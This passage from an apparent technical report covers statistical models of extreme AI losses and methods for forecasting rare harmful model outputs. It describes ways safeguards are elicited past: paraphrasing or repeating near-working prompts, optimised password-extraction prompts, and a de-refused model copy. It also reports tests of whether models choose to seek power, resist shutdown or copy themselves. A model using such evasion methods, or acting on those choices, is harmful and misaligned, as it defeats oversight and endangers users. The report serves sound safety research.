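| $1 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| $10 million | Effectively zero | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 710 |
| $100 million | Effectively zero | 1 in 610,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| $1 billion | Effectively zero | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 35,000 |

The chance of a loss above $100 million is about 1.6 in a million under the lognormal and 2 in 10,000 under the power law, which is roughly 120 times higher. If the company has 1,000 costly failures a year, it should expect such a loss every 610 years under the lognormal and every five years under the power law. A regulator who allowed a chance of 1 in 100,000 per failure would pass the company on the lognormal estimate, but the power-law estimate is 20 times that limit.

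The normal distribution is obviously a poor model of these losses. To put one loss in 100 above $1 million, it needs a standard deviation of about $426,000, which makes 49% of the losses negative, meaning that almost half the failures would produce a gain. A loss of $100 million is 235 standard deviations above the mean, and the model gives it a probability with about 12,000 zeros after the decimal point.

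The lognormal model is a normal distribution on a scale of powers of ten, where the median loss of $10,000 is 4 and the 99th percentile of $1 million is 6. The 99th percentile of a normal distribution is 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, so the standard deviation on this scale is 0.86. A loss of $100 million is 8, or 4.65 standard deviations above the median. Under the power law, each hundredfold increase in loss divides the exceedance probability by the same factor. The probability falls from 50% at $10,000 to 1% at $1 million, a factor of 50, so it is 0.02% at $100 million.

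### Sums, products and cascades

A normal distribution typically comes from adding many small, independent effects, such as refunds of a few dollars to thousands of customers.

A lognormal distribution arises when effects multiply. The cost of a data leak might be the number of customers affected, times the records lost per customer, times the cost per record, times a factor for how long the leak went unnoticed. If all four are three times their usual size, the cost is 81 times its usual size. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, so by the central limit theorem the logarithm of the cost is roughly normal.

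Cascades can produce power laws even when nothing about any single agent is extreme. For example, a faulty AI agent may pass its fault to other agents, each of which may pass it on again. Each faulty agent can reach many others, which each have a small, independent chance of catching the fault. If each faulty agent passes the fault to an average of 0.5 others, the chance that a single fault reaches 100 agents or more is about 2 in 100 billion. If the average is exactly one, that chance is about 8%, and the chance of reaching 10,000 or more is still 0.8%. In this second case, the size of the outbreak has a power-law tail with a tail index of one half.

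Shared failures can have the same effect without a cascade. When many companies depend on one AI model, a fault in it affects them all at once, and the total harm grows with the number of companies. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, note that firm sizes follow a power law with a tail index of about 1. If the number of customers per AI provider followed the same power law, and every customer of a failed provider lost a similar amount, total losses would have the same tail index.

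Downey, in *The Long Tail of Disaster*, describes how multiplying a heavy-tailed quantity by another quantity usually gives a heavy-tailed result. Asteroid sizes have a long tail, so the sizes of the craters they leave on the Moon do too, even though impact speed and angle also matter. About 250 craters in a million are at least 100 km wide, but Downey shows that a lognormal distribution fitted to all the craters predicts fewer than one.

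Even if each kind of failure has lognormal costs, the combined costs can have a heavier tail than a single lognormal fitted to them. Say half the company's losses come from a predictable product and half from an erratic one. Both have a median loss of $10,000, but the 99th percentile is about $146,000 for the predictable product and about $1.84 million for the erratic one. The combined distribution matches the two original points almost exactly, but its chance of a loss above $100 million is about one in 100,000, six times the single lognormal's estimate.

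### Could abrupt changes in AI behaviour produce a heavy tail?

In theory, normal and lognormal models could understate extreme harm from AI systems. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, considers an AI system governed by a single variable, such as computing power or the strength of attacks on its safeguards. Below a critical level, the system is stable and the loss is zero. Above that level, the stable state disappears and the system jumps to a different one, with a loss that depends on the size of the jump. Perrier concludes that if the jump size follows a power law near the critical level, the tail of the losses also looks like a power law.

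This toy model has no data behind it, and its conclusion depends on what one assumes about the varying quantity. In Perrier's main example, the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the critical level. If that distance has a normal tail and the loss is proportional to the jump, the losses have a thinner tail than a normal distribution. To get a power law, either the varying quantity must already have a power-law tail, or the loss must grow without bound as the system approaches the critical level from above. The second assumption produces a power law from ordinary fluctuations, but it means that a system barely past the critical level does more damage than one far past it, which is hard to imagine. Perrier acknowledges that other kinds of tail are possible. The argument gives a reason to check for heavy tails in systems that change abruptly, but no estimate of how heavy they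 are.

### Infinite variance and infinite mean

The simplest power law, the Pareto distribution, is

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α, for x of at least m

where m is the smallest loss to which the law applies and α is the tail index. In the company's case, α is about 0.85 and m about $4,420. Real companies have smaller losses than that, so analysts usually claim a power law only for the tail and describe the rest separately.

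The mean of a distribution is the sum of all possible losses, each weighted by its probability. In a power law with tail index α, losses ten times as large are 10^α times as rare, so each tenfold range of losses adds 10^(1 − α) times as much to the mean as the range below it. If α is 1.5, each range adds about a third as much as the one before, and the mean is finite. If α is 0.85, each range adds 1.41 times as much, and the sum grows without limit. The mean is infinite whenever α is 1 or less. The variance depends on squared losses, so the factor is 10^(2 − α), and the variance is infinite whenever α is 2 or less.

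| Tail index | Mean | Variance | Effect of ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Finite | Finite | Typical error of the average shrinks 3.2-fold |
| 1.5 | Finite | Infinite | Typical error of the average shrinks 2.2-fold |
| 0.85 | Infinite | Infinite | The average itself typically rises by half or more |

The problem is easy to miss because any real set of losses has a finite average. With 1,000 losses from the company's power law, there is an 82% chance that none exceeds $100 million. The average loss in such samples is about $88,000. A single loss above $100 million would add at least $100,000 to a sample's average, more than doubling it. An analyst whose sample had no loss that large could compute a standard error and publish a reassuring interval for the mean, even though the power law has no finite mean.

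A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean, which here is about $71,000. But the standard deviation is seven times as large, so estimating the mean to within 20% would require a sample of about 4,700 losses.

The central limit theorem does little to justify using a normal model for extreme total losses. Its standard version requires a finite variance. When the variance is infinite, sums of many losses tend towards non-normal stable distributions, which also have power-law tails. Even when the variance is finite, the theorem doesn't describe the far tail. If the total of 100 power-law losses is extreme, the cause is almost always a single extreme loss, so the probability of a very large total is about 100 times the probability that a given loss is that large.

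Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposes a measure of how slowly averages settle. By his definition, a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3 needs about 60 observations to match 30 from a normal distribution. He reports 543, but that figure comes from a shortcut formula that does not follow from the definition. His broader point still holds, because the same definition gives several thousand observations for a tail index of 1.25, even though the mean is finite.

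Tail indices this low are common in published estimates. Chen and Wang collect values of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and from nuclear accidents, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses. For banks' losses from fraud, errors and failed systems, estimates were below 1 in six of eight business lines, but significantly so in only two. None of these estimates is for AI, but cyber losses may be the closest comparison, since software faults and attacks can also spread through shared systems.

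An infinite mean also reverses the usual case for insurance, because pooling losses makes very large payments more likely for each member. Ten companies, each facing one loss from the power law in the example, agree to split the total equally. For each member to pay more than some very large amount, one of the ten has to suffer a loss ten times that size. A loss ten times as large is about 1/7.1 as likely, but any of the ten companies could suffer it. The chance of a very large payment is therefore 10 / 7.1, or 1.41 times what each company faced alone. With a tail index of 1.5, pooling would cut that chance by about two thirds.

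### Fitting only the largest losses

The difficulty so far comes from fitting one curve to every loss and trusting it far beyond most of them. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima and of values beyond a high threshold, offers a way to leave out the small losses. A theorem from the 1970s shows that for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold follow approximately the same family of curves. This is the generalised Pareto distribution:

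P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy / β)^(−1/ξ)

Here y is the amount above the threshold, β sets the scale, and ξ (xi) is the shape parameter. If ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential, e^(−y/β). If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with a tail index of 1/ξ, so the variance is infinite when ξ ≥ 0.5 and the mean is infinite when ξ ≥ 1.

Above a threshold of $1 million, the company's power law has a ξ of about 1.18 and a β of about $1.18 million. One loss in 100 exceeds the threshold, and the formula gives a one in 50 chance that such a loss also exceeds $100 million. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 2 in 10,000, as before. The formula is useful because the analyst can estimate ξ and β from the losses above $1 million without assuming anything about smaller losses.

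But few losses exceed $1 million. If the company has records of 10,000 losses, about 100 are above that threshold, and a standard 95% interval for the tail index runs from about 0.68 to 1.02. Across that interval, the chance that a loss exceeds $100 million ranges from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 11,000, and the mean loss may be finite or infinite. The interval also assumes that losses above the threshold follow a power law.

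The threshold must be high enough to exclude losses that do not follow the curve, but low enough to leave sufficient data to fit. As a rough rule, Chen and Wang suggest using the top 1% to 5% of the data. Analysts often draw a Hill plot, which shows the estimated tail index at every threshold, and choose one where the estimates stay level. The estimates level off near the top 5% for the Alberta wildfire costs, but they never level off for some data, including a set of AT&T share prices. Another common check, plotting the average excess against the threshold, does not work when the mean is infinite.

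Extreme value theory can overstate extreme harm if the true tail keeps getting steeper, as a lognormal's does. The lognormal's ξ is zero in theory, but only at thresholds far above any real data. Near $1 million, the company's lognormal falls about as steeply as a power law with a tail index of 1.3. The equivalent index rises to 1.9 at $10 million and 2.4 at $100 million. An analyst who measured the steepness at $1 million and assumed it stayed the same would get an estimate for $100 million that was about 12 times too high.

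### Testing for a power law

For decades, researchers identified power laws by plotting exceedance probability against size on logarithmic scales and looking for a straight line. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) show in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that other distributions can also look straight on such a plot, and that fitting a line to it can give a badly wrong exponent. They propose a four-part test.

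The analyst starts by estimating the tail index with maximum likelihood, which finds the value that makes the observed losses most probable. For a threshold u and k losses above it, the estimate is

α = k / [ln(x₁/u) + … + ln(xₖ/u)]

Five losses of $1.2, $1.5, $2.5, $6 and $30 million, with a threshold of $1 million, give an estimated tail index α of 0.75. With k = 5 losses, the standard error is about α/√k, or 0.33, so these losses establish little about the tail.

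The analyst fits the power law at each candidate threshold and chooses the threshold with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the fitted one. This distance grows when the threshold is so low that the fit includes losses that don't follow the power law, or so high that few losses remain and chance variation is larger.

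The best-fitting power law may still fit the data poorly. To check, the analyst simulates data sets, typically about 2,500, that follow the fitted power law above the threshold and resemble the real data below it. The analyst then fits a new power law to each simulated set and measures the gap between the data and the fit. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if 10% or fewer of the simulated sets have a larger gap than the real data.

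Passing this check means only that the power law is plausible. In the last part, the analyst fits a rival distribution, such as the lognormal, to the same tail and compares the likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the data under each model. The logarithm of their ratio is positive if the power law fits better and negative if the lognormal does. A significance test then shows whether chance could explain the difference. If it could, the data don't show which distribution fits better.

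Clauset and colleagues applied the test to 24 data sets, from earthquakes to book sales, that others had claimed followed power laws. The power law was plausible in 17. But the comparison ruled out the lognormal in only one of the 24, the sizes of files sent over the web, and the power law had failed the simulation check on that data set.

In Clauset and colleagues' data on wars, the choice between a power law and a lognormal determines whether the estimated mean is finite. The data cover 115 wars between 1816 and 1980, about 70 of them above the threshold. The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test, with an exponent of 1.7. As they define it, the exponent is one higher than the tail index used here, so the tail index is 0.7 and the mean is infinite. A lognormal, which has a finite mean, fitted slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

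### Why small samples cannot separate them

The power-law and lognormal curves are close over the range that a small sample covers. On logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line, while a lognormal bends slowly downwards. If the lognormal is wide, the bend becomes obvious only across losses that differ by several factors of ten, and few losses are large enough to show it.

Clauset and colleagues checked this with simulated data, using only values above a threshold. One of their distributions was a lognormal with almost the same spread as the company's. With 100 values or fewer, the test could not reject the power law, even though the data came from a lognormal. The same happened with an exponential distribution, whose tail is much thinner. More data fixed the problem, but higher thresholds required more data.

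Counting extreme losses takes even longer. Under the company's power law, one loss in 5,000 exceeds $100 million. By the rule of three, the company would need about 15,000 losses, none above $100 million, to reject that rate at 95% confidence. A loss above $100 million before then would be strong evidence against the lognormal, but the company would get that evidence only after bearing the loss.

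Even a very large data set does not settle how to extrapolate to extreme events. Downey fitted a lognormal model of energy to about 800,000 earthquakes in Southern California. The model matched the small earthquakes well, but it predicted that about 33 in a million would reach magnitude 4 or above, when about 1,800 in a million did. At magnitude 5, it underestimated their frequency by a factor of about 10,000.

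Downey then used a log-t model, which is like a lognormal with thicker tails and corresponds to a mixture of lognormals with different spreads. The model fitted the tail closely and predicted an earthquake above magnitude 8, larger than any in the data, about every 43 years. The US Geological Survey, which also uses knowledge of faults, expects one every 522 years.

Using older Californian data, Clauset and colleagues found that a lognormal and a power law with a gradual cut-off both fitted large earthquakes much better than a pure power law did. Their result differs from Downey's partly because they fitted only earthquakes above a threshold. Downey fitted a lognormal to all the earthquakes, so the far more numerous small ones determined its shape. A lognormal fitted to everyday AI failures is likely to have the same weakness as Downey's, even if one fitted to serious failures would do well.

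### The case for the lognormal

The lognormal is a plausible model for many harms because they result from several factors multiplied together. It always has a finite mean and variance, so an insurer can set a premium and a regulator can compare expected losses. Clauset and colleagues' results suggest that tail data will rarely rule it out. Its errors far out in the tail may not matter for budgeting ordinary losses.

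A lognormal distribution can produce extreme values more often than its finite variance suggests. Taleb points out that it behaves almost like a normal distribution when its spread is small and much like a power law when its spread is large. He concludes that the old debate over whether wealth follows a lognormal or a power law has little practical significance.

That is reasonable for averages within the range of the data, but not for extrapolation. In the company's case, the power law gives a chance about six times as high as the lognormal at $10 million, 120 times at $100 million and 9,000 times at $1 billion. Clauset and colleagues note that forecasts of large earthquakes and meteor impacts can also differ enormously between models that the data can't distinguish. When neither model can be rejected, reporting only the lognormal's 1.6 in a million hides the most important uncertainty in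 the estimate. The power law's 2 in 10,000 is no better established, but reporting both figures at least shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of model.

When the data can't show which model fits the tail, knowing how losses arise can sometimes settle the choice. If each customer runs a separate copy of a system and no fault can spread, the lognormal is a sensible choice because each loss is well described as a product of ordinary factors. If thousands of customers share one model, or agents pass instructions to one another, one fault can cause many losses, which is a reason to expect a heavier tail.

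### Losses that have a ceiling

Defenders of the lognormal can also object that no real loss is infinite, and Taleb and Cirillo (2015) agree in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, and a war cannot kill more people than exist. Such limits make the mean and variance finite. But if the limit is far above every recorded loss, the sample average is just as misleading as it would be without a limit, because the data look the same.

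A ceiling on losses makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on where the ceiling is set. The next table uses the company's power law and counts any loss above the ceiling as equal to the ceiling.

| Largest possible loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|
| $100 million | $108,000 |
| $1 billion | $163,000 |
| $1 trillion | $507,000 |
| $100 trillion | $1.04 million |

With a ceiling of $1 trillion, losses above $1 billion account for 73% of the mean, although only one loss in 35,000 is that large. A company with 1,000 recorded losses has a 97% chance of having none above $1 billion in its records. Under the lognormal model, a ceiling of $1 billion or more would barely change the mean of $71,000.

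To estimate such a mean, Taleb and Cirillo first stretch the scale of losses so that the ceiling moves to infinity, which hardly changes values far below the ceiling. They then fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the stretched data and convert the result back to the original scale. They call this estimate the shadow mean because it cannot be seen directly in the data. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the same method to pandemic deaths, which also appear to have an infinite mean if one ignores the size of the world's population.

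An analyst can impose a ceiling more simply by cutting the distribution off there and spreading the missing probability over smaller losses, or by counting all larger losses as equal to the ceiling, as in the table. Taleb and Cirillo object that both methods create an abrupt, artificial change in the distribution at the ceiling. For the company's losses above $1 million, with a ceiling of $1 trillion, the mean is about $40 million with the cut-off, $44 million with the shadow method and $48 million with the table's method. The choice of ceiling matters far more than the choice of method, since lowering the ceiling to $1 billion reduces the mean from the table's method to $13 million.

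Chen and Wang defend models with an infinite mean. They accept that the amount of money in the world is finite, but argue that such models often fit the data better and that adding a bound can give varying or even misleading results. Most of the $507,000 mean comes from an assumption about losses nobody has recorded, although the figure looks like a measurement.

The quantity of chlorine on site gives a defensible ceiling on the harm a chemical plant can cause. An AI model used by one company might have a ceiling too, such as the value of the accounts it can access. For a model that millions of people use, or one that could help someone start an epidemic, the only certain ceilings are the size of the economy and of the population. Those ceilings are so high that applying them leaves the chance of a loss above $100 million at 2 in 10,000.

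## Can the worst cases in a small test predict the worst cases in deployment?

Analysts can fit a tail to the risks of individual queries as well as to losses. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 1,000 queries, finds no harmful answer, and expects a million queries after release. The developer can still find out which test queries came closest to producing harm, because each has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, called its elicitation probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mainly at Anthropic, uses the ten riskiest test queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query in deployment will be.

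### A line through the ten riskiest queries

The method starts with an estimate of each test query's elicitation probability p, which it converts into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a riskier query. If p is one in a million, −ln p is 13.8 and the score is −2.63. If p is one in 10,000, the score is −2.22. The score can take any value, so extending a line on this scale never gives a probability above 1.

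In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score estimates the level that roughly 1 query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest estimates the level that 1 in 100 reaches. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithms of these shares, then extend it to rarer queries. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after one of the three shapes that extreme value theory allows for the distribution of a large sample's maximum. If the scores have this kind of tail, each equal increase in score divides the share of queries above it by about the same factor, so the points fall close to a straight line.

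Say the line in an invented test passes through one in a million at the tenth highest score and one in 10,000 at the highest. For n queries, it is

score = 0.405 × log₁₀ n − 3.44

| Number of queries | Forecast score of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
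| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

Testing one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no harm, but the line forecasts that a million queries will include one that produces harm about once in every 15 times it is asked.

That figure is only a typical value. Even if the line were exactly right, the riskiest of a million queries would have an elicitation probability between 3.6% and 20% in nine out of ten deployments. The line is also uncertain, because ten points determine its slope only to within about a third. If the line passes through the same value at 1,000 queries but is a third shallower or steeper, the forecast for a million queries becomes 1.7% or 16%, respectively.

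### Worst query, frequency and total risk

Jones and colleagues call the highest elicitation probability among n queries the worst-query risk. They also forecast the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

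In the invented test, the line reaches an elicitation probability of 10% at about one query in 2.6 million, which is the behaviour frequency for a 10% threshold. The aggregate risk over a million queries is about 74%, far above the riskiest query's 1 in 15, because the small probabilities of many queries add up.

### Tests on Claude models

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics in dangerous chemistry and biology. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and versions of each from before safety training.

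They compared the tail fit, which uses only the ten riskiest test queries, with a lognormal baseline, which assumes that −ln p is lognormally distributed and fits that distribution to all the test queries. The baseline therefore extrapolates from ordinary queries. The errors below are average differences between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the true value, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

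| Forecast | Tail fit | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (a factor of 50) | 2.4 (250) |
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, from 100 queries | 0.84 (7) | 3.31 (2,000) |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 (6) | 4.04 (11,000) |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 (20) | 2.5 (300) |

The tail fit was better throughout, but its typical error was still large, at a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the tail fit's worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Given the average error, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of well over 100 on average. With 1,000 test queries instead of 100, the tail fit's average error fell from 2.0 to 1.3, while the lognormal's hardly changed.

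Most of these errors concern very small probabilities. To save computing time, Jones and colleagues measured the chance that the model would answer with one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from its token probabilities without sampling. A model can convey the same information in many other sentences, so this chance is much smaller than the chance of a harmful answer. They used the probability of a single revealing word in that sentence as the behaviour frequency.

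They also ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers per query and counting those that contained the revealing word. The average error in the worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no riskier than the worst in the test gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of three. This test extended the line to 10,000 queries at most.

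The method also worked on harmless-looking inputs. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. In estimating the share of instructions that led the model to choose the bad option, the tail fit had an average error of 1.05, compared with 4.10 for the lognormal. Answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

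### Why a small error in height becomes a large error in frequency

The lognormal's typical error was about five times the tail fit's for worst-query risk, but roughly 300 to 1,900 times for behaviour frequency. The invented test shows why. A lognormal that passes through the same two points, one in a million and one in 10,000, bends slightly below the straight line. For a million queries, it forecasts a worst-query risk of 2.2% instead of 6.5%, a threefold difference. But it forecasts that one in 170 million queries has an elicitation probability above 10%, instead of one in 2.6 million, a 64-fold difference.

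Worst-query risk grows slowly with the number of queries. On the straight line, going from one million to ten million queries raises it only from 6.5% to 16%. To find a behaviour frequency, the analyst starts from a risk threshold and works out how many queries it takes to reach it. If the forecast risk is too low by a factor of three, the estimated number of queries will therefore be too high by far more than a factor of three.

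Developers therefore need a much better tail model to estimate how often users will find a reliable way around the safeguards than to estimate how risky the worst query will be.

### New wordings and altered models

The fixed sentence was a stand-in because sampling enough answers to each query was too expensive. Angell and colleagues used their importance sampling estimates of the real elicitation probabilities instead. They put 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests in a test set and used it to forecast the other 70%. If F is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, then

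chance that the worst of n new queries is above the threshold = 1 − Fⁿ

If 3 of 2,000 test queries are above 10%, there is about a 78% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will be above 10%.

The forecasts matched the remaining queries closely, but this was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The second set was little more than twice the size of the first. A random split almost always puts some paraphrases of each request in both sets, so the remaining queries were new wordings of requests already tested. The formula also does not extrapolate beyond the test data, so it gives a zero chance of exceeding any threshold above the highest value in the test.

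In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri extrapolated across blends of two models instead of across queries. They used Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, and a copy altered to stop refusing requests. They blended the two models' token scores in different proportions to make a series of models running from the altered copy to the original. They then measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request, stopping where compliance became too rare to count. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell in a roughly straight line as the original's share increased, and they extended that line to the original model. For example, if blends with 60%, 70% and 80% of the original complied 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, the line would give a rate of one in 100,000 for the original.

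Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. They asked whether it could separate requests that the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those it would not. It did this as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but not that its probabilities are accurate. It also beat a simple version of importance sampling that drew every answer from the altered copy, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important. Nothing guarantees that the line stays straight, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not for other models or behaviours.

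### When the test contains no sign of the tail

Suppose that one query in 5,000 in the invented deployment uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of including none of these queries, and in that case the ten highest scores would give the same line as before. Extending the line to 100,000 queries gives a worst-query risk of 1 in 60 and about a 12% chance of at least one harmful answer. But the deployment would contain about 20 queries with the trick and produce about ten harmful answers.

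Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that forecasts also fail on real queries. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat and measured the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which came from two open-weight families and had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set.

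Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to several causes. A rare kind of input that is missing from the test makes the forecast too low, as in the example with the trick. A curved tail can make the forecast too high or too low, depending on which way it curves. The last cause is chance, which affects even a straight tail and usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 queries as a one-in-1,000 query, but sometimes it is a one-in-10,000 query that turned up by chance. On a logarithmic scale, its average rarity is closer to one in 1,800. Treating it as one in 1,000 makes the line too steep, which may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high about two thirds of the time.

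A developer can't count on that excess as a safety margin. Another analysis of WildChat prompts used a similar score to make forecasts for a deployment ten times the size of the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and slightly too high with 5,000.

### When deployment differs from the test

Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, and say they did not study what happens when the mix changes. Schwarzer and Niekum studied this using a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. When the test contained only the mildest attempts to extract the password and the deployment contained the other attempts, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled.

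They also prove that two mixes of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases once the deployment is large enough. A developer could compare test queries with real traffic, find no important difference and still miss the one query in 100,000 that matters. The proof makes it hard to accept Jones and colleagues' suggestion that their forecasts could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. For worst-query risk, their largest deployments were 900 times the size of the test, whereas a billion queries would be a million times the size of a 1,000-query test.

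### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. At each step of extra training, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast results on the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. This is meant to give the model a straight tail that a small test can reveal.

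Training can also make a model more predictable by making it less safe. In an early version of the password game, training cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked the adjustments that would have raised an input's risk.

With that restriction, training reduced the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60, which makes the typical error about eight times smaller. Training the model only to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. In a second test, where an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from ordinary training to do the task well. A simple correction to the forecasts afterwards raised these two factors to 52 and 26, respectively. Schwarzer and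 Niekum designed both tests so that the original forecasts would usually miss a rare, dangerous kind of input.

The results on real prompts were weaker. After the first training runs on toxic WildChat prompts, the models mostly replied with asterisks. Gentler training left the model able to answer normally, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

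The risk score covers only the first token of an answer, so a model could improve its score by leaking the password a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer answers from each of several models with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its answers, and the trained model in none. A developer using this kind of training would need a similar check that is kept out of the training, since training against a measure of risk can make the measure less reliable. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the most capable chatbots.

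### Repeated queries and users who adapt

None of these studies tested what happens when queries depend on one another. Jones and colleagues generated each query separately, and the formula that Angell and colleagues use is valid only for independent queries. Real users rephrase their questions and copy prompts from one another. If the ten riskiest queries in a test are ten wordings of the same request, the line describes how risk varies with wording and tells the developer little about other requests. Repetition in deployment can make the forecast too high. A million queries that consist of 10,000 distinct ones, each sent 100 times, contain only 10,000 chances to include a very risky query. In the invented test, the worst-query forecast should then be 1 in 460, not 1 in 15.

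Users who adapt are a more serious problem because they deliberately look for the tail. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 60 has about an 81% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 100 tries, so someone who notices that a prompt nearly works only has to repeat it. Rewording a request can also make a harmful answer more likely. Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 100 harmful requests and got at least one harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B for 17% of the requests. When they used the riskiest of 25 paraphrases of each request, the share rose to 64%. For Phi-4, it rose from 5% to 31%.

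Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model, but they did not test this. The closest evidence comes from the password game, where Schwarzer and Niekum included a few prompts that a computer search had optimised to make the model leak. These made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When some users search this way, the number of queries is a poor measure of exposure, because a few hundred deliberate attempts can expose a weakness that a million ordinary queries would not.

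Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, using the queries that people send. For a chatbot that receives a million queries a day, the developer would then have to extend the line by a factor of 365 to cover the next year, compared with 365,000 from a test of 1,000 queries. New tricks would also affect the scores once people began to use them. The developer would have to estimate the elicitation probability of each of the million daily queries, but could reduce the computation by sampling each query a few times and continuing only with those that might be among the riskiest.

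## What do records of AI incidents show about the tail?

Researchers use records of past incidents to find out how much damage follows from harmful answers and how often it is extreme, because tests and forecasts cover only the answers themselves. Most of these records are collections of news stories and were not designed as statistical samples.

### Four records and where their entries come from

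The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues report that by mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, most of them news articles, and that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the submissions. Human editors review the submissions and group reports of the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead takes clusters of articles from a commercial news service and uses a language model to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

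The AI Incident Tracker at MIT uses a language model to classify the AIID's reports and rate their severity, and does not collect events of its own. The largest record is a dataset that Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe in *RiskNet*. They started with about 683 million news items and other records, and used keywords and a language model to find 264,776 reports of specific AI incidents. They then grouped reports that seemed to describe the same event.

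| Record | Size | How events enter | How it records harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | 1,460 incidents | Volunteers submit reports and editors review them | In words; one entry can cover a single victim or hundreds |
| OECD monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | A language model filters news articles | By type, such as death or psychological harm |
| MIT tracker | 1,498 incidents | A language model classifies AIID reports | Ratings from 0 to 5 |
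| RiskNet | 54,386 incidents | A language model filters news and older databases | Labels for type and severity, and a legal risk level |

The published descriptions of these records don't mention a consistent measure of money lost or people killed. The records also overlap. MIT uses the AIID's entries, and the AIID is one of RiskNet's sources, so agreement among the three is weak confirmation.

Even the number of incidents depends on how a record handles repeated coverage. The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a long feature or a report of a lawsuit published months after an event can be counted as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one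 individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

### What a rating from 0 to 5 can show

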